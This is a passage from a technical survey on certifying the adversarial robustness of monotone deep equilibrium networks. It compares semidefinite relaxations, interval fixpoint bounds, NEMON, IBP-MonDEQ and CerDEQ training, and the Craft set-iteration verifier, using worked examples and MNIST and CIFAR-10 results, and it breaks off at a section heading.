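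Shor's relaxation is usually not exact on larger networks. It is the first level of the Lasserre hierarchy, whose higher levels include products of more variables. Under mild conditions, the bounds converge to the true optimum as the level increases. However, the matrix at the second level has one row for every distinct entry of P. For 784 pixels and 87 neurons, that is 380,628 rows, so Chen and colleagues use only the first level.

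### Three models from one encoding

The first model, called the Robustness Model, applies the relaxation directly to each incorrect class's score minus the correct class's score. It maximises each difference over the ball and certifies the image if all the maxima are negative. With ten classes, this takes up to nine semidefinite programs per image.

The second, the Lipschitz Model, estimates one Lipschitz constant for all images, in any chosen norm. To do so, it also has to encode the slope s of each ReLU:

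s(s − 1) ≤ 0, sa ≥ 0, (s − 1)a ≥ 0.

These constraints force the slope s to be 1 if a is positive and 0 if a is negative, and allow any value from 0 to 1 if a is zero. The Jacobian J of the fixpoint with respect to the input satisfies J = D(WJ + U), where D is the diagonal matrix of slopes. The Lipschitz constant is at most the largest value of hᵀVJδ, where δ is an input change of length 1 and h is a weighting of the scores with limited size.

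J alone would add 87 × 784 = 68,208 unknowns. Chen and colleagues avoid this by solving for a vector g instead:

g − WᵀDg = Vᵀh, which gives hᵀVJδ = gᵀDUδ.

Implicit differentiation uses the same technique. The drawback here is that the relaxation has to approximate several new products, such as those between slopes and g.

The third, the Ellipsoid Model, finds an ellipsoid {s : ‖Qs + h‖₂ ≤ 1} that contains every score vector the ball can produce, where Q and h are now the ellipsoid's unknown shape and position. The program maximises the determinant of Q because a larger determinant means a smaller volume. To ensure that the ellipsoid contains every score vector, the program requires an identity like the one for two neurons, with 1 − ‖Qs + h‖² on the left. It also includes another quadratic inequality for every pair of neurons, which holds because ReLU's slope never exceeds 1.

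The maximum over the ellipsoid of a rival class's score minus the correct class's score is ‖Q⁻¹d‖₂ − dᵀQ⁻¹h, where d has a 1 for the rival, a −1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. One semidefinite program therefore covers all nine rivals, and the ellipsoid also describes how the scores vary together. However, the ellipsoid may contain scores that the network cannot produce, and these can prevent certification.

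The size of the positive semidefinite matrix largely determines how long each program takes. For d inputs, n neurons and K classes:

| Model | Rows of the matrix | MNIST, 87 neurons | Programs to solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 1 + d + n | 872 | up to 9 per image |
| Lipschitz | 1 + 2d + 4n + 2K | 1,937 | 1 in total |
| Ellipsoid | 1 + d + n | 872 | 1 per image |

The size of the matrix does not depend on depth, because a monDEQ has only one state to describe, whereas in the feedforward version every layer adds its own neurons. The matrix also includes rows for the input, since the constraints multiply states by inputs. On MNIST, the input accounts for 784 of the 872 rows. For colour images from CIFAR-10, a network with the same 87 neurons would need 3,160 rows and thirteen times as many entries.

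### Results on MNIST

Chen and colleagues tested the models on the monDEQ with 87 neurons and m = 20, using the first 100 MNIST test images. The network classifies 99 of these correctly. The last column counts the images on which PGD failed to change a correct prediction.

| Ball | Robustness Model | Ellipsoid Model | Lipschitz Model | Not broken by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, ε = 0.1 | 99 | 99 | 91 | 99 |
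| ℓ∞, ε = 0.01 | 99 | 92 | 24 | 99 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.05 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 82 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |

On a laptop, the Robustness Model took about 1,350 seconds per image, the Ellipsoid Model about 500, and the Lipschitz Model about half an hour for all images together.

At the smallest ℓ∞ radius, the Robustness Model certifies every image that PGD does not break. At 0.05, 58 images are neither certified nor broken. Müller and colleagues later ran a different attack on the same network, and only 75 images withstood it at 0.05 and 8 at 0.1, so some of the 58 are not robust. Their set-based verifier certified 30 images at 0.05, so others are robust even though the relaxation could not certify them.

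Adding bounds on the states might tighten the Robustness Model. Raghunathan and colleagues bounded every hidden neuron before solving, and without the resulting constraints their relaxation left over 90% of images uncertified. In a monDEQ, the monotone constraint already keeps the states bounded. Summing the equations zᵢ(zᵢ − aᵢ) = 0 gives zᵀ(I − W)z = zᵀ(Ux + b), and the left-hand side is at least m‖z‖². But this limits only ‖z‖, and the Robustness Model has no separate bounds for individual neurons, which an enclosure of the fixpoint could supply.

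The Lipschitz results are less impressive than they look. In the ℓ2 norm, the simple bound, ‖U‖₂/m times the norm of the readout, is 4.80. The Lipschitz Model lowers this only to 4.67, and both certify 91 images. In the ℓ∞ norm, the Lipschitz Model gives 108.84, much lower than the 824.14 Chen and colleagues report for the simple bound, but the simple bound certified no images at ε = 0.01.

Much of this difference comes from how Chen and colleagues converted the simple bound to the ℓ∞ norm. They multiplied the bound on the fixpoint's movement by √784 = 28, and then by the readout's ℓ∞ norm. Multiplying the finished ℓ2 constant, 4.80, by 28 is equally valid and gives 134.4. With the usual factor of √2, the simple bound limits the change in the score gap to √2 · 4.80 · 28 · ε ≈ 190ε, while the criterion they use with the semidefinite bound allows for a change of 2 · 108.84 · ε ≈ 218ε. On this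 network, the simple bound therefore certifies every image that the half-hour semidefinite computation does, without needing a solver.

### Are monotone networks weak in the ℓ∞ norm?

At ε = 0.1, PGD found adversarial examples for none of the correctly classified images in the ℓ2 norm and for 84 of them in the ℓ∞ norm. Chen and colleagues suggest from these results that monDEQs are much more robust to ℓ2 than to ℓ∞ perturbations.

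However, for any classifier, robustness to ℓ∞ perturbations of size ε implies robustness to ℓ2 perturbations of size ε, because the ℓ∞ box contains the ℓ2 ball. On MNIST, the box's corners are 28 times as far from the center as the ball's surface, so at ε = 0.1 the experiment compares perturbations of ℓ2 length up to 0.1 with perturbations of length up to 2.8. The Robustness Model also certified all 99 correctly classified images for the box with ε = 0.01, whose corners are at an ℓ2 distance of 0.28, nearly three times the radius of the tested ℓ2 ball.

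Chen and colleagues report results only for an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, but a meaningful test would include radii of 1 to 3. When Revay and colleagues attacked a different monDEQ on MNIST with ℓ2 perturbations up to 5, it misclassified more than half of the images. The data therefore show that the network Chen and colleagues tested is fragile in the ℓ∞ norm at 0.05 and above, but not that it is unusually robust in the ℓ2 norm.

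Chen and colleagues also contrast their monDEQ with ordinary networks, which they describe as robust on MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, citing Raghunathan and colleagues. But all three networks in the cited experiment were trained to be robust, two with certificates in the objective and one with PGD attacks. The monDEQ was not, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of architecture from that of training.

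Equilibrium networks can achieve good ℓ∞ certificates when trained for them. In *CerDEQ*, Li, Wang and Lin (2022) trained one this way and reached a certified error of 64.72% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, the best result at the time among models with standard convolutional and linear layers.

### The size limit

Chen and colleagues used Mosek, a commercial solver, and put its limit at matrices with about 5,000 rows. The limit is lower in practice, and Chiu and Zhang describe 986 rows as already close to what such solvers can handle, because the worst-case time grows with the sixth power of the number of rows. The CIFAR-10 problem with 3,160 rows is within Chen and colleagues' limit but exceeds Chiu and Zhang's.

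Low-rank methods avoid storing the full matrix P by writing it as LLᵀ, where L has only a few columns. This form makes P positive semidefinite automatically. Ten columns reduce the 380,628 distinct entries of the MNIST matrix to 8,720 unknowns. The problem is no longer convex, so the method may stop at a poor solution, but the multipliers still give a valid bound. On a feedforward network trained against attacks, Chiu and Zhang certified 76.2% of images, close to the 77.4% for which PGD found no successful attack. The branch-and-bound verifier α,β-CROWN certified 67.2% before it ran out of time.

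Solvers that run on graphics cards have extended this idea to much larger problems. In *cuHALLaR*, Aguirre, Cifuentes and colleagues (2025) solved a problem with over 8 million rows in 142 seconds. The problem was matrix completion, the task of filling in missing entries of a table. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) reports that another solver, cuLoRADS, handles certain problems with 170 million rows within minutes. Speed on matrix completion does not guarantee speed on a network's constraints, but the 87-neuron Robustness Model has only about a thousand constraints, so such a solver would be worth trying.

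Methods that exploit the layers of a feedforward network are harder to adapt to monDEQs. One first-order method computes its gradients with a fixed number of passes through the layers and uses memory proportional to the number of neurons. Chen and colleagues considered adapting it but noted that computing each gradient in a monDEQ would require solving fixpoint equations.

In *SDP-CROWN*, Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) consider even the best semidefinite solvers impractical for networks with more than 10,000 neurons. They therefore use the relaxation only to tighten the linear bounds that a standard verifier passes from layer to layer, adding one parameter per layer. On a CIFAR-10 network with 65,000 neurons, their verifier certified 63.5% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 8/255, while the other bound-propagation verifiers they tested certified at most 6%. They derive the bound for ℓ2 balls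 and can extend it to other input sets, such as ellipsoids, but the verifier still needs a finite list of layers.

The remaining option is to exploit sparsity. If most variables never appear in the same constraint, several small matrices can replace the large one. *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) notes that the layers of a feedforward network suit this approach. In a fully connected monDEQ, every neuron's equation contains every other neuron, so the large matrix can hardly be split. Convolutional monDEQs are more promising because most of their weights are zero. Chen and colleagues left them to future work, and the book *Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (2022) says that its methods can apply to monDEQs.

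As of early December 2026, no one appears to have used any of these tools to certify a larger monDEQ. Tong Chen's own web page for the 2021 paper now lists the verifier by Müller and colleagues as the state of the art, and that verifier does not use semidefinite programming.

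## Interval bounds as a second fixpoint problem

The semidefinite programs of Chen and colleagues took minutes per image, whereas interval bounds on a monDEQ can take only about as much computation as running the network twice. In 2021 and 2022, several groups published the idea of writing one equation whose solution contains a lower and an upper bound for every neuron. This equation has the same form as the network's own but twice as many unknowns, so a fixpoint solver can handle it. The monotone constraint guarantees a unique solution for the network, but it does not guarantee a unique or useful one for the bounds.

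### One equation for both bounds

Let l and u be lower and upper bounds on the state z, and let p and q be lower and upper bounds on Ux + b over the perturbation ball. The lowest possible value of Wz combines positive weights with lower bounds and negative weights with upper bounds. Split W into W⁺, which keeps the positive entries, and W⁻, which keeps the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. Then

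W⁺l + W⁻u + p ≤ Wz + Ux + b ≤ W⁺u + W⁻l + q.

In a monDEQ the same state appears on both sides of the equation, so the bounds have to reproduce themselves:

l = ReLU(W⁺l + W⁻u + p),
u = ReLU(W⁺u + W⁻l + q).

This second fixpoint problem is a DEQ with 2n neurons, which Li and colleagues call the adjoint DEQ. In *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Interval Bound Propagation*, Wei and Kolter (2022) interpret its solution as the result of interval bound propagation through infinitely many layers with the same weights.

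Any solution with l ≤ u encloses the fixpoint of every input in the ball. For any such input x and any state z between l and u, the inequality above implies that f(x, z) also lies between l and u, because ReLU is non-decreasing. So the continuous map f(x, ·) takes the box [l, u] into itself, and by Brouwer's theorem it has a fixpoint there. A monDEQ has only one fixpoint for each input, so that fixpoint must be in the box. Li and colleagues prove the enclosure differently, by running the network's iteration and the interval iteration side by side from zero. If the bounds enclose the state after one step, they also enclose it after the next, and therefore in the limit. Their proof requires both iterations to converge.

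Adding and subtracting the two arguments of ReLU shows why convergence is a problem. The centre (l + u)/2 is multiplied by W, but the half-width (u − l)/2 is multiplied by W⁺ − W⁻ = |W|. The monotone constraint limits W but does little to limit |W|. Strong negative feedback, which is harmless in W, becomes positive feedback in |W| and amplifies the widths.

### Why an ordinary monDEQ defeats it

In the two-neuron example, with the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.05 around (0.2, 0.5), Ux ranges over [0.6, 0.8] for the first neuron and [0.2, 0.4] for the second. The interval equation is

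l₁ = ReLU(−4u₁ − u₂ + 0.6), u₁ = ReLU(−4l₁ − l₂ + 0.8),
l₂ = ReLU(l₁ − 4u₂ + 0.2), u₂ = ReLU(u₁ − 4l₂ + 0.4).

Iterating from zero leads to the box [0, 0.8] × [0, 1.2] after six steps. This box bounds the output between −1.2 and 0.8, while the output's true range is 0.0154 to 0.0615. Using a smaller ball hardly helps, because even for the single input (0.2, 0.5), the equation has the solution [0, 0.7] × [0, 1.0] in addition to the exact one.

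The ball of radius 0.05 also has a meaningless solution in which each upper bound is below its lower bound, with lower bounds of (0.148, 0.110) and upper bounds of (0.098, 0.060). Such extra solutions come from the self-weights of −4. A single neuron with a self-weight of −2 and an input of 1 has three solutions: l = u = 1/3, the interval from 0 to 1, and its reverse. A self-weight w between −1 and 0 does not break uniqueness by itself, but when w is −1 or below, one of the principal minors of the doubled system, 1 − w², is no longer positive. The system then fails the P-matrix condition, so it cannot have exactly one solution for every input.

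Large negative self-weights are normal in monDEQs. In the formula W = (1 − m)I − AᵀA + B − Bᵀ, every diagonal entry is at most 1 − m, so every self-weight in the 87-neuron MNIST network with m = 20 is at most −19.

Damping removes this problem. One step of forward-backward splitting with α = 0.1 is

z₁ ← ReLU(0.5z₁ − 0.1z₂ + 0.1(x₁ + x₂)),
z₂ ← ReLU(0.1z₁ + 0.5z₂ + 0.1(x₂ − x₁)).

Each neuron now has a positive weight on itself, so its lower bound depends on its own lower bound instead of its upper bound. Solving the interval version of these equations shows that each neuron stays within 0.025 of its value at the centre of the ball. Any α up to 0.2 gives the same bounds. At α = 0.25 the self-weights are negative again, and each interval's half-width doubles to 0.05.

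There is a way to get this box without any damping. If the other neurons are fixed, zᵢ appears on both sides of its own equation, and for Wᵢᵢ < 1 one can solve for it:

zᵢ = ReLU( Σⱼ≠ᵢ Wᵢⱼzⱼ + (Ux + b)ᵢ ) / (1 − Wᵢᵢ).

This describes the same fixpoint without self-weights. In the example, the equations become z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − z₂)/5 and z₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁ + z₁)/5. Ordinary interval bounds on them again give half-widths of 0.025. The original interval equation was loose because it combined a neuron's lowest value with the same neuron's highest value.

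The tighter box still doesn't certify the ball:

| Bounds | First neuron | Second neuron | Lowest output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamped interval equation | [0, 0.8] | [0, 1.2] | −1.2 |
| Damped interval equation | [0.098, 0.148] | [0.060, 0.110] | −0.0115 |
| Tightest possible box | [0.104, 0.142] | [0.065, 0.104] | 0 |
| Exact set of fixpoints | [0.104, 0.142] | [0.065, 0.104] | 0.0154 |

At radius ε = 0.05, the damped equation gives an output of 0.0385 ± 0.05, which is too wide an interval for a certificate. Even the tightest box around the true fixpoints has a lowest output of exactly 0, which is still too low. The box combines the first neuron's minimum, at input (0.15, 0.45), with the second neuron's maximum, at (0.15, 0.55), although no input produces both. For a general radius ε, the tightest box gives a lowest output of (1 − 20ε)/26, so no method that keeps only a box of states can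 certify a radius of 0.05 or more here. The damped equation certifies only radii below 1/26 ≈ 0.038, while the ℓ2 Lipschitz bound certified radii up to 0.068.

One solution is to use a shape that retains the correlations between neurons, such as a zonotope. The groups working on interval fixpoints instead changed the networks, as Gowal and colleagues had done for feedforward networks.

### Contraction in the ℓ∞ norm

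Jafarpour, Davydov and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Implicit Networks via Non-Euclidean Contractions*, replace the monotone constraint with a condition on the rows of W:

μ(W) = maxᵢ ( Wᵢᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ |Wᵢⱼ| ) < 1.

The quantity μ is called the ℓ∞ matrix measure. The equation without self-weights explains what it does. The condition is equivalent to requiring

Σⱼ≠ᵢ |Wᵢⱼ| / (1 − Wᵢᵢ) < 1 for every i,

so if no other neuron changes by more than t, neuron i changes by less than t. Repeating the update is then a contraction when we measure distance by the largest change in any neuron, and there is exactly one fixpoint. The interval version has the same absolute row sums, so it is a contraction too. In the two-neuron example, μ is −4 + 1 = −3 and each update shrinks distances at least fivefold.

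Jafarpour and colleagues prove their result with damping, which also covers other activations with slopes between 0 and 1. They repeat

z ← (1 − α)z + α · f(x, z)

and show that it converges for every α up to 1/(1 − w), where w is the most negative self-weight, or 0 if there is none. For the example this limit is 1/5.

The same row condition bounds how far the fixpoint moves. Let t be the largest change in any neuron when each input coordinate changes by at most ε. For the neuron that changes most, the equation without self-weights gives

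(1 − Wᵢᵢ)t ≤ Σⱼ≠ᵢ |Wᵢⱼ|t + ‖U‖∞ε, and therefore t ≤ ‖U‖∞ε/(1 − μ(W)),

where ‖U‖∞ is the largest row sum of |U|. This bound is already in the ℓ∞ norm, so it needs no factor √d. In the two-neuron example it gives 2 · 0.05/4 = 0.025 again. Jafarpour and colleagues replace μ with 0 when it is negative, which would give 0.1 here. For ReLU, as the derivation shows, this replacement is unnecessary.

If each neuron has its own scale η_i > 0, the condition becomes Wᵢᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ |Wᵢⱼ|ηⱼ/ηᵢ < 1, which is easier to satisfy. The two-layer network with a weight of 3 and a monotonicity margin of −0.5 satisfies it, for instance with scales of 1 and 4. The condition is also weaker than El Ghaoui and colleagues' condition on the largest eigenvalue of |W|, because it keeps the signs of the diagonal entries.

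The scaled condition makes I − W diagonally dominant up to scaling, so by a standard theorem there is a positive diagonal matrix Λ with 2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ ≻ 0. This is the uniqueness condition of Revay and colleagues, and a ReLU network that satisfies it becomes a monDEQ once its neurons are rescaled. However, a monDEQ need not satisfy the scaled condition. The matrix W = [[0, −2], [2, 0]] has a margin of 1, but its two scaled row sums multiply to 4, so at least one of them is 2 or more and the condition fails for every scaling.

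For training, Jafarpour and colleagues build W from a free matrix T:

W = T − diag(|T|1) + γI,

where 1 is the vector of ones and γ < 1 is the designer's limit on μ. The formula subtracts the sum of the absolute values in each row of T from the diagonal entry, which brings Wᵢᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ |Wᵢⱼ| down to Tᵢᵢ − |Tᵢᵢ| + γ, at most γ. It reaches every matrix with μ(W) ≤ γ, because Tᵢᵢ can be negative and make up any remaining difference.

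Jafarpour and colleagues call the resulting model a non-Euclidean monotone operator network (NEMON). With 100 neurons on MNIST, it averaged 97.72% accuracy, compared with 97.62% for a monDEQ. Adding the Lipschitz bound to the training loss made the bound about a hundred times smaller. On CIFAR-10, the NEMONs had higher certified accuracy than a monDEQ at ℓ∞ radii and resisted PGD attacks better. The monDEQ's bound was converted from ℓ2 with the factor √d, which accounts for part of the difference in certified accuracy but does not affect the PGD result.

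### The mixed-monotone embedding

A Lipschitz constant describes the worst case over all inputs, but interval bounds can use the fact that some neurons stay inactive throughout a particular ball. Jafarpour, Abate and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Certificates for Implicit Neural Networks*, therefore return to the interval equation and change how it treats the diagonal. Let P contain the diagonal of W and its positive off-diagonal entries, and let N contain its negative off-diagonal entries. Their equation is

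l = ReLU(Pl + Nu + p),
u = ReLU(Pu + Nl + q).

This is the interval form of the equation without self-weights, with the term Wᵢᵢlᵢ or Wᵢᵢuᵢ moved back inside the ReLU. It rests on the theory of mixed-monotone systems, whose update splits into a part that increases with the state and a part that decreases. A neuron's effect on itself needs no splitting, because the neuron has only one value at a time and the lower bound is the lowest that value can be.

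If μ(W) < 1, with or without scales, there is exactly one solution, and induction over a damped iteration again proves enclosure. For an ordinary feedforward network, W is triangular with a zero diagonal, and suitable scales always exist. Davydov, Jafarpour and colleagues (2022), in *Comparative Analysis of Interval Reachability for Robust Implicit and Feedforward Neural Networks*, prove that in this case the embedding gives exactly the bounds of interval bound propagation. They also prove that if the largest eigenvalue of |W| is below 1, the undamped interval iteration also converges, but its bounds are never tighter than the embedding's.

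A further gain comes from the readout. Instead of bounding each score and then subtracting, Jafarpour, Abate and colleagues subtract the rows of V first. With g = v_y − v_j, the score gap to a rival class j, apart from the readout's constant term, is at least

g⁺l + g⁻u.

Bounding the difference between two scores directly cancels the uncertainty from any neuron that contributes equally to both. This bound is never looser than the one obtained by bounding each score separately, but it cannot recover correlations between neurons. In the two-neuron example, the readout is already a difference, so the bound stays the same.

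Jafarpour and colleagues compared these methods on a 100-neuron NEMON with ordinary training on MNIST. The times are for all 10,000 test images at one radius.

| Method | Time | Certificates |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ Lipschitz bound | 2.3 s | fewer than the embedding |
| Undamped interval equation | 218.1 s | none at any tested radius |
| Embedding, separate scores | 9.1 s | more than the Lipschitz bound |
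| Embedding, score differences | 11.3 s | most |

The undamped equation failed, as the two-neuron example suggests it would. The formula for W makes self-weights negative by subtracting whole rows of weights from the diagonal, and μ(W) < 1 does not ensure that the undamped equation has a unique solution. The long running time of the undamped iteration suggests that it often failed to converge. At larger radii, even the best method certified far fewer images than withstood PGD and a one-step gradient attack. Some of the images that withstood the attacks may not be robust, so we can't tell how much of this difference comes from loose bounds.

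Davydov and colleagues then put the embedding into the training objective. For each training image, they solve the interval equation, take the worst-case score gaps and compute the loss as if an attacker had achieved them. They weight this loss at 0.75 and the ordinary loss at 0.25, and increase the radius gradually because starting at the full radius makes training unstable. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 on MNIST, implicit networks with 100 neurons averaged a certified accuracy of 83.13%. Feedforward networks of similar size (about 93,000 parameters, compared with 90,000) reached 79.26% using interval bound propagation.

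PGD reduced the implicit networks' accuracy to 85.84%, so loose bounds lowered certified accuracy by at most 2.7 points. PGD reduced the accuracy of implicit networks trained without the robust objective to 8.04%. The comparison with feedforward networks is less informative, because the baseline had narrow, fully connected layers that shrank from 100 neurons to 25. Gowal and colleagues had certified 91.95% of MNIST images at the much larger radius of 0.3 with a convolutional network.

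### IBP-MonDEQ

Wei and Kolter keep the original interval equation and restrict the weights so that it always has exactly one solution. Their layer, IBP-MonDEQ, satisfies this restriction by construction, with a margin m that the designer chooses, as in a monDEQ.

The monotone theory indicates what kind of restriction is sufficient. The doubled weight matrix acts as W on centres and as |W| on half-widths, so the doubled equation satisfies the monotone constraint if I − W and I − |W| are both strongly monotone. The second requirement implies the first, since dᵀWd is at most |d|ᵀ|W||d|. It is therefore enough that

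dᵀ|W|d ≤ (1 − m)‖d‖² for every vector d, with m > 0.

This rules out the two-neuron example, where the symmetric part of |W| has an eigenvalue of 5. More generally, it excludes any self-weight of −1 or less, so the network cannot use the strong negative feedback that an ordinary monDEQ can. Davydov and colleagues object that the convergence conditions of IBP-MonDEQ limit what such networks can express.

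The restriction becomes more severe as the network grows. In a network of 400 neurons with random weights of ±a, the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of W is about a√800, so the monotone constraint permits a up to about 0.035. The largest eigenvalue of |W| is 400a, and keeping it below 1 requires a below 0.0025, a limit fourteen times smaller. The row condition of Jafarpour and colleagues gives about the same limit as the |W| condition, because the sign of one diagonal entry matters little among 400 weights.

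Wei and Kolter report certified ℓ∞ robustness comparable to that of explicit networks of similar size. Li and colleagues report a certified error of 66.87% for IBP-MonDEQ on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255.

### CerDEQ

Li and colleagues ensure a unique solution by requiring the spectral norm of the doubled weight matrix to be below 1, which is a stricter but simpler condition. They prove that this norm equals the larger of ‖W‖₂ and ‖|W|‖₂. Since ‖|W|‖₂ is always at least as large as ‖W‖₂, the condition is equivalent to ‖|W|‖₂ < 1.

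CerDEQ makes W orthogonal after every update, using five iterations of an algorithm by Björck and Bowie that moves all singular values towards 1. It then divides the result by √n, because ‖|O|‖₂ is at most √n for an n × n orthogonal matrix O. One could instead divide any W by a number slightly above ‖|W|‖₂, but Li and colleagues found that networks scaled in similar ways ended up with many singular values close to zero, so they behaved as if they had fewer channels. In a 70-epoch comparison on CIFAR-10, CerDEQ's method gave a certified error of 67.21%, compared with 68.66% for a network that used spectral normalisation.

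The rest of the training method adapts techniques that Shi and colleagues developed for interval training of feedforward networks. The objective combines the worst-case loss with the ordinary loss. During a warm-up, while the radius grows to its target, the objective also penalises loose bounds and an imbalance between active and inactive neurons. Li and colleagues choose the initial size of U so that a DEQ layer's output interval is on average no wider than its input interval. They apply batch normalisation to Ux but not to the state, whose running averages are unavailable while the solver runs.

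The CIFAR-10 network stacks two convolutional DEQ layers and a linear one, and has as many parameters as the main baseline, a seven-layer convolutional network. The results below are for an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 after 200 epochs. They are averages over five runs, except in the second row.

| Network | Standard error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|
| CerDEQ | 50.34% | 64.98% |
| CerDEQ, best run | 49.97% | 64.72% |
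| Seven-layer convolutional | 51.72% | 65.58% |
| Wide-ResNet | 51.95% | 65.91% |
| ResNeXt | 53.68% | 66.91% |

The advantage over the convolutional baseline averages 0.6 points, and both models have standard deviations of about 0.25. The best run is 0.31 points better than the 65.03% published by Shi and colleagues. On Tiny-ImageNet at the same radius, Li and colleagues report a certified error of 94.45%, one point below the convolutional network's 95.44%. They call this an improvement of nearly 20%, which is true relative to the small certified accuracies of 5.55% and 4.56%.

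Li and colleagues attribute the gain to interval widths that converge instead of growing with depth. In their measurements, the output interval of an ordinary convolutional network grew by several orders of magnitude over eight layers, while CerDEQ's converged over the same number of iterations. But the scaling also makes the feedback very weak. In a linear layer of 400 neurons, it limits the spectral norm of W to 1/20, so Wz* is at most 5% as long as z*, and the fixpoint differs from the single feedforward layer ReLU(Ux + b) by no more than that. CerDEQ's advantage may therefore come partly from having few layers, and the experiments do not include a feedforward network with the same three layers and W removed.

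For the best network, a 20-step PGD attack produced an error of 62.1%, and the certified error was 64.72%. A perfect verifier could therefore have certified at most another 2.6% of the images, so training had made the interval bounds nearly tight. The network misclassifies most of the images counted in the certified error even without an attack.

### Certified training since then

The CerDEQ results date from an earlier stage of certified training. Li and colleagues report that the certified error of the seven-layer network had fallen from 68.44% with Gowal and colleagues' 2018 method to 65.03% by 2021. Feedforward methods have since developed in directions that the interval fixpoint does not cover.

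One direction is to change the neurons themselves. In an ℓ∞-distance network, each neuron computes the ℓ∞ distance between its input and its weight vector, so its output cannot change by more than its input does in that norm. According to the summary in appliedAI's *boosting certified robustness of l infinity distance nets*, Zhang and colleagues considerably raised the certified robustness of these networks in 2022 with a better loss function, often beating the best earlier results on CIFAR-10 by many points. On Tiny-ImageNet, their network had a slightly better certified error than CerDEQ, 94.22%, but a worse standard error. Li and colleagues, who cite this figure, restricted their main claim to regular convolutional and linear layers, which excludes such networks.

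Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, propagate intervals only for a small box inside the ball, placed where the loss is likely to be high, so the intervals need not be tight over the whole ball. Smaller boxes cause much smaller approximation errors, so the training objective restricts the network less. Their method, SABR, improved both standard and certified accuracy over earlier certified defences across several datasets and radii. De Palma (2026) continues this work on ReLU networks by using empirically robust networks as teachers.

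In *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Serialized Random Smoothing*, Gao, Hou and colleagues (2024) argue that deterministic methods for DEQs, both interval and Lipschitz, cannot certify networks on large datasets and apply only to particular kinds of DEQ. They also say that interval bounds usually give loose certified radii because errors accumulate in deep networks. This objection to interval bounds fits a stack of layers better than an interval fixpoint, whose widths stay bounded once the contraction condition holds. For CerDEQ, the small difference between certified and PGD error also suggests that loose bounds are no longer the main problem. The restriction to particular kinds of DEQ is harder to answer, since the interval methods get their tight bounds by excluding most monDEQs.

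With this restriction, solving the interval equation takes only about as long as two ordinary forward passes, which is fast enough to repeat for every image at every training step. But the designer has to choose the verifier before training and give up most of the feedback between neurons. SABR can use looser intervals because more precise verifiers for feedforward networks, such as α,β-CROWN, can certify the finished network. Using the same strategy with equilibrium networks would require a verifier that is more precise than interval bounds and accepts any monDEQ.

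## Iterating the solver on sets until containment

Müller and colleagues' verifier, Craft, accepts any ReLU monDEQ, including those not trained for verification. Like Kleene iteration, it runs the fixpoint solver on a set of states instead of a single state, but it never joins a new set to the old one. It first iterates until containment, when an abstract step returns a set that lies inside the set it started from. Containment proves that the new set holds the fixpoint of every input in the perturbation ball. Craft can then shrink the set further until it is small enough to prove that the score gap is positive.

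### Why the joins can go

Joins make a set cover every state that a loop visits. Goubault and Putot (2008), in *Perturbed affine arithmetic for invariant computation in numerical program analysis*, analyse a digital filter, a loop that computes each output from the last two outputs and the last three inputs. If the inputs lie between 0 and 1, the outputs after many passes range from −1.091 to 2.757, but earlier outputs can reach 2.824 on the eighth pass and −1.121 on the thirteenth. Ruling out overflow requires a range that includes these earlier outputs, so Goubault and Putot use joins. With a join after every 16 passes, their analysis gives [−1.3, 2.824].

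Only the fixpoints of a monDEQ matter, so a verifier can drop the joins. This makes the sets much smaller, but the final set is no longer guaranteed to cover every pass. The usual argument for soundness relies on that coverage, so Craft needs a different one.

### The containment theorem

Let X be the perturbation ball, S a set of solver states, and S′ = g#(X, S) the closed set that an abstract step returns. The theorem is:

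if S′ ⊆ S, then S′ contains the fixpoint of every input in X.

To prove this, suppose the ordinary solver runs on any input x in X, starting from any state in S. The abstract step covers every possible result, so the first step leads to a state in S′. Since S′ is contained in S, the second step also leads to a state in S′, and so does every later step. The solver converges to the fixpoint of x, and S′ is closed, so it contains that fixpoint.

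Forward-backward splitting (with a small enough step size) and Peaceman-Rachford splitting both converge on a monDEQ from any starting state, so S can be any nonempty set, however the verifier found it. For Peaceman-Rachford splitting, a state is a pair (z, u), so containment has to hold for the set of pairs.

The abstract step must cover every pairing of an input in X with a state in S. This is easy to get wrong with zonotopes, because their error terms link each state to the input that produced it. Take a single neuron with z = ReLU(−0.5z + x), where x ranges from 2 to 4 and plain iteration converges. Write x = 3 + e, with e between −1 and 1, and start from z = 2, the fixpoint for x = 3. The first step gives 2 + e, which ranges over [1, 3]. If the second step uses the same e for the state and the input, it gives 2 + 0.5e, which ranges over [1.5, 2.5]. This interval lies inside the previous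 one but misses some of the fixpoints 2x/3, which range from 1.33 to 2.67. A proper abstract step pairs every x with every z in [1, 3] and returns [0.5, 3.5], which is not contained in [1, 3]. Craft avoids the error by rewriting a set with fresh error terms before using it as the outer set of a comparison.

Brouwer's theorem, used earlier to show that interval bounds enclose the fixpoints, gives the same conclusion here if S is convex and compact (closed and bounded), as every zonotope is. For each x, the solver step is a continuous map from S into itself, so it has a fixpoint in S, which must be the network's fixpoint for x. Applying the step once more shows that this fixpoint is also in S′. In *Epsilon-inflation with contractive interval functions*, Mayer (1998) describes this use of Brouwer's theorem as a way for computers to prove that equations have solutions, with examples such as eigenvalues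 and singular values.

The argument from Brouwer's theorem requires only that the solver step has no fixpoints besides the network's own, which is true of forward-backward splitting for every α > 0. Containment after one such step is therefore a valid proof even if α is too large for the solver to converge, a case that the theorem of Müller and colleagues does not cover.

A verifier can also take several steps before it compares sets. Müller and colleagues prove that if the set after s more steps lies inside the set those steps started from, the later set contains all the fixpoints. The proof is the same, with s solver steps treated as one. With several steps, the solver must converge for this result to hold. In the two-neuron example with x = (0.2, 0.5), plain iteration from (0, 0) cycles forever with a period of two, so the set containing only (0, 0) returns to itself after two steps but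 does not contain the fixpoint.

### Tightening the set after containment

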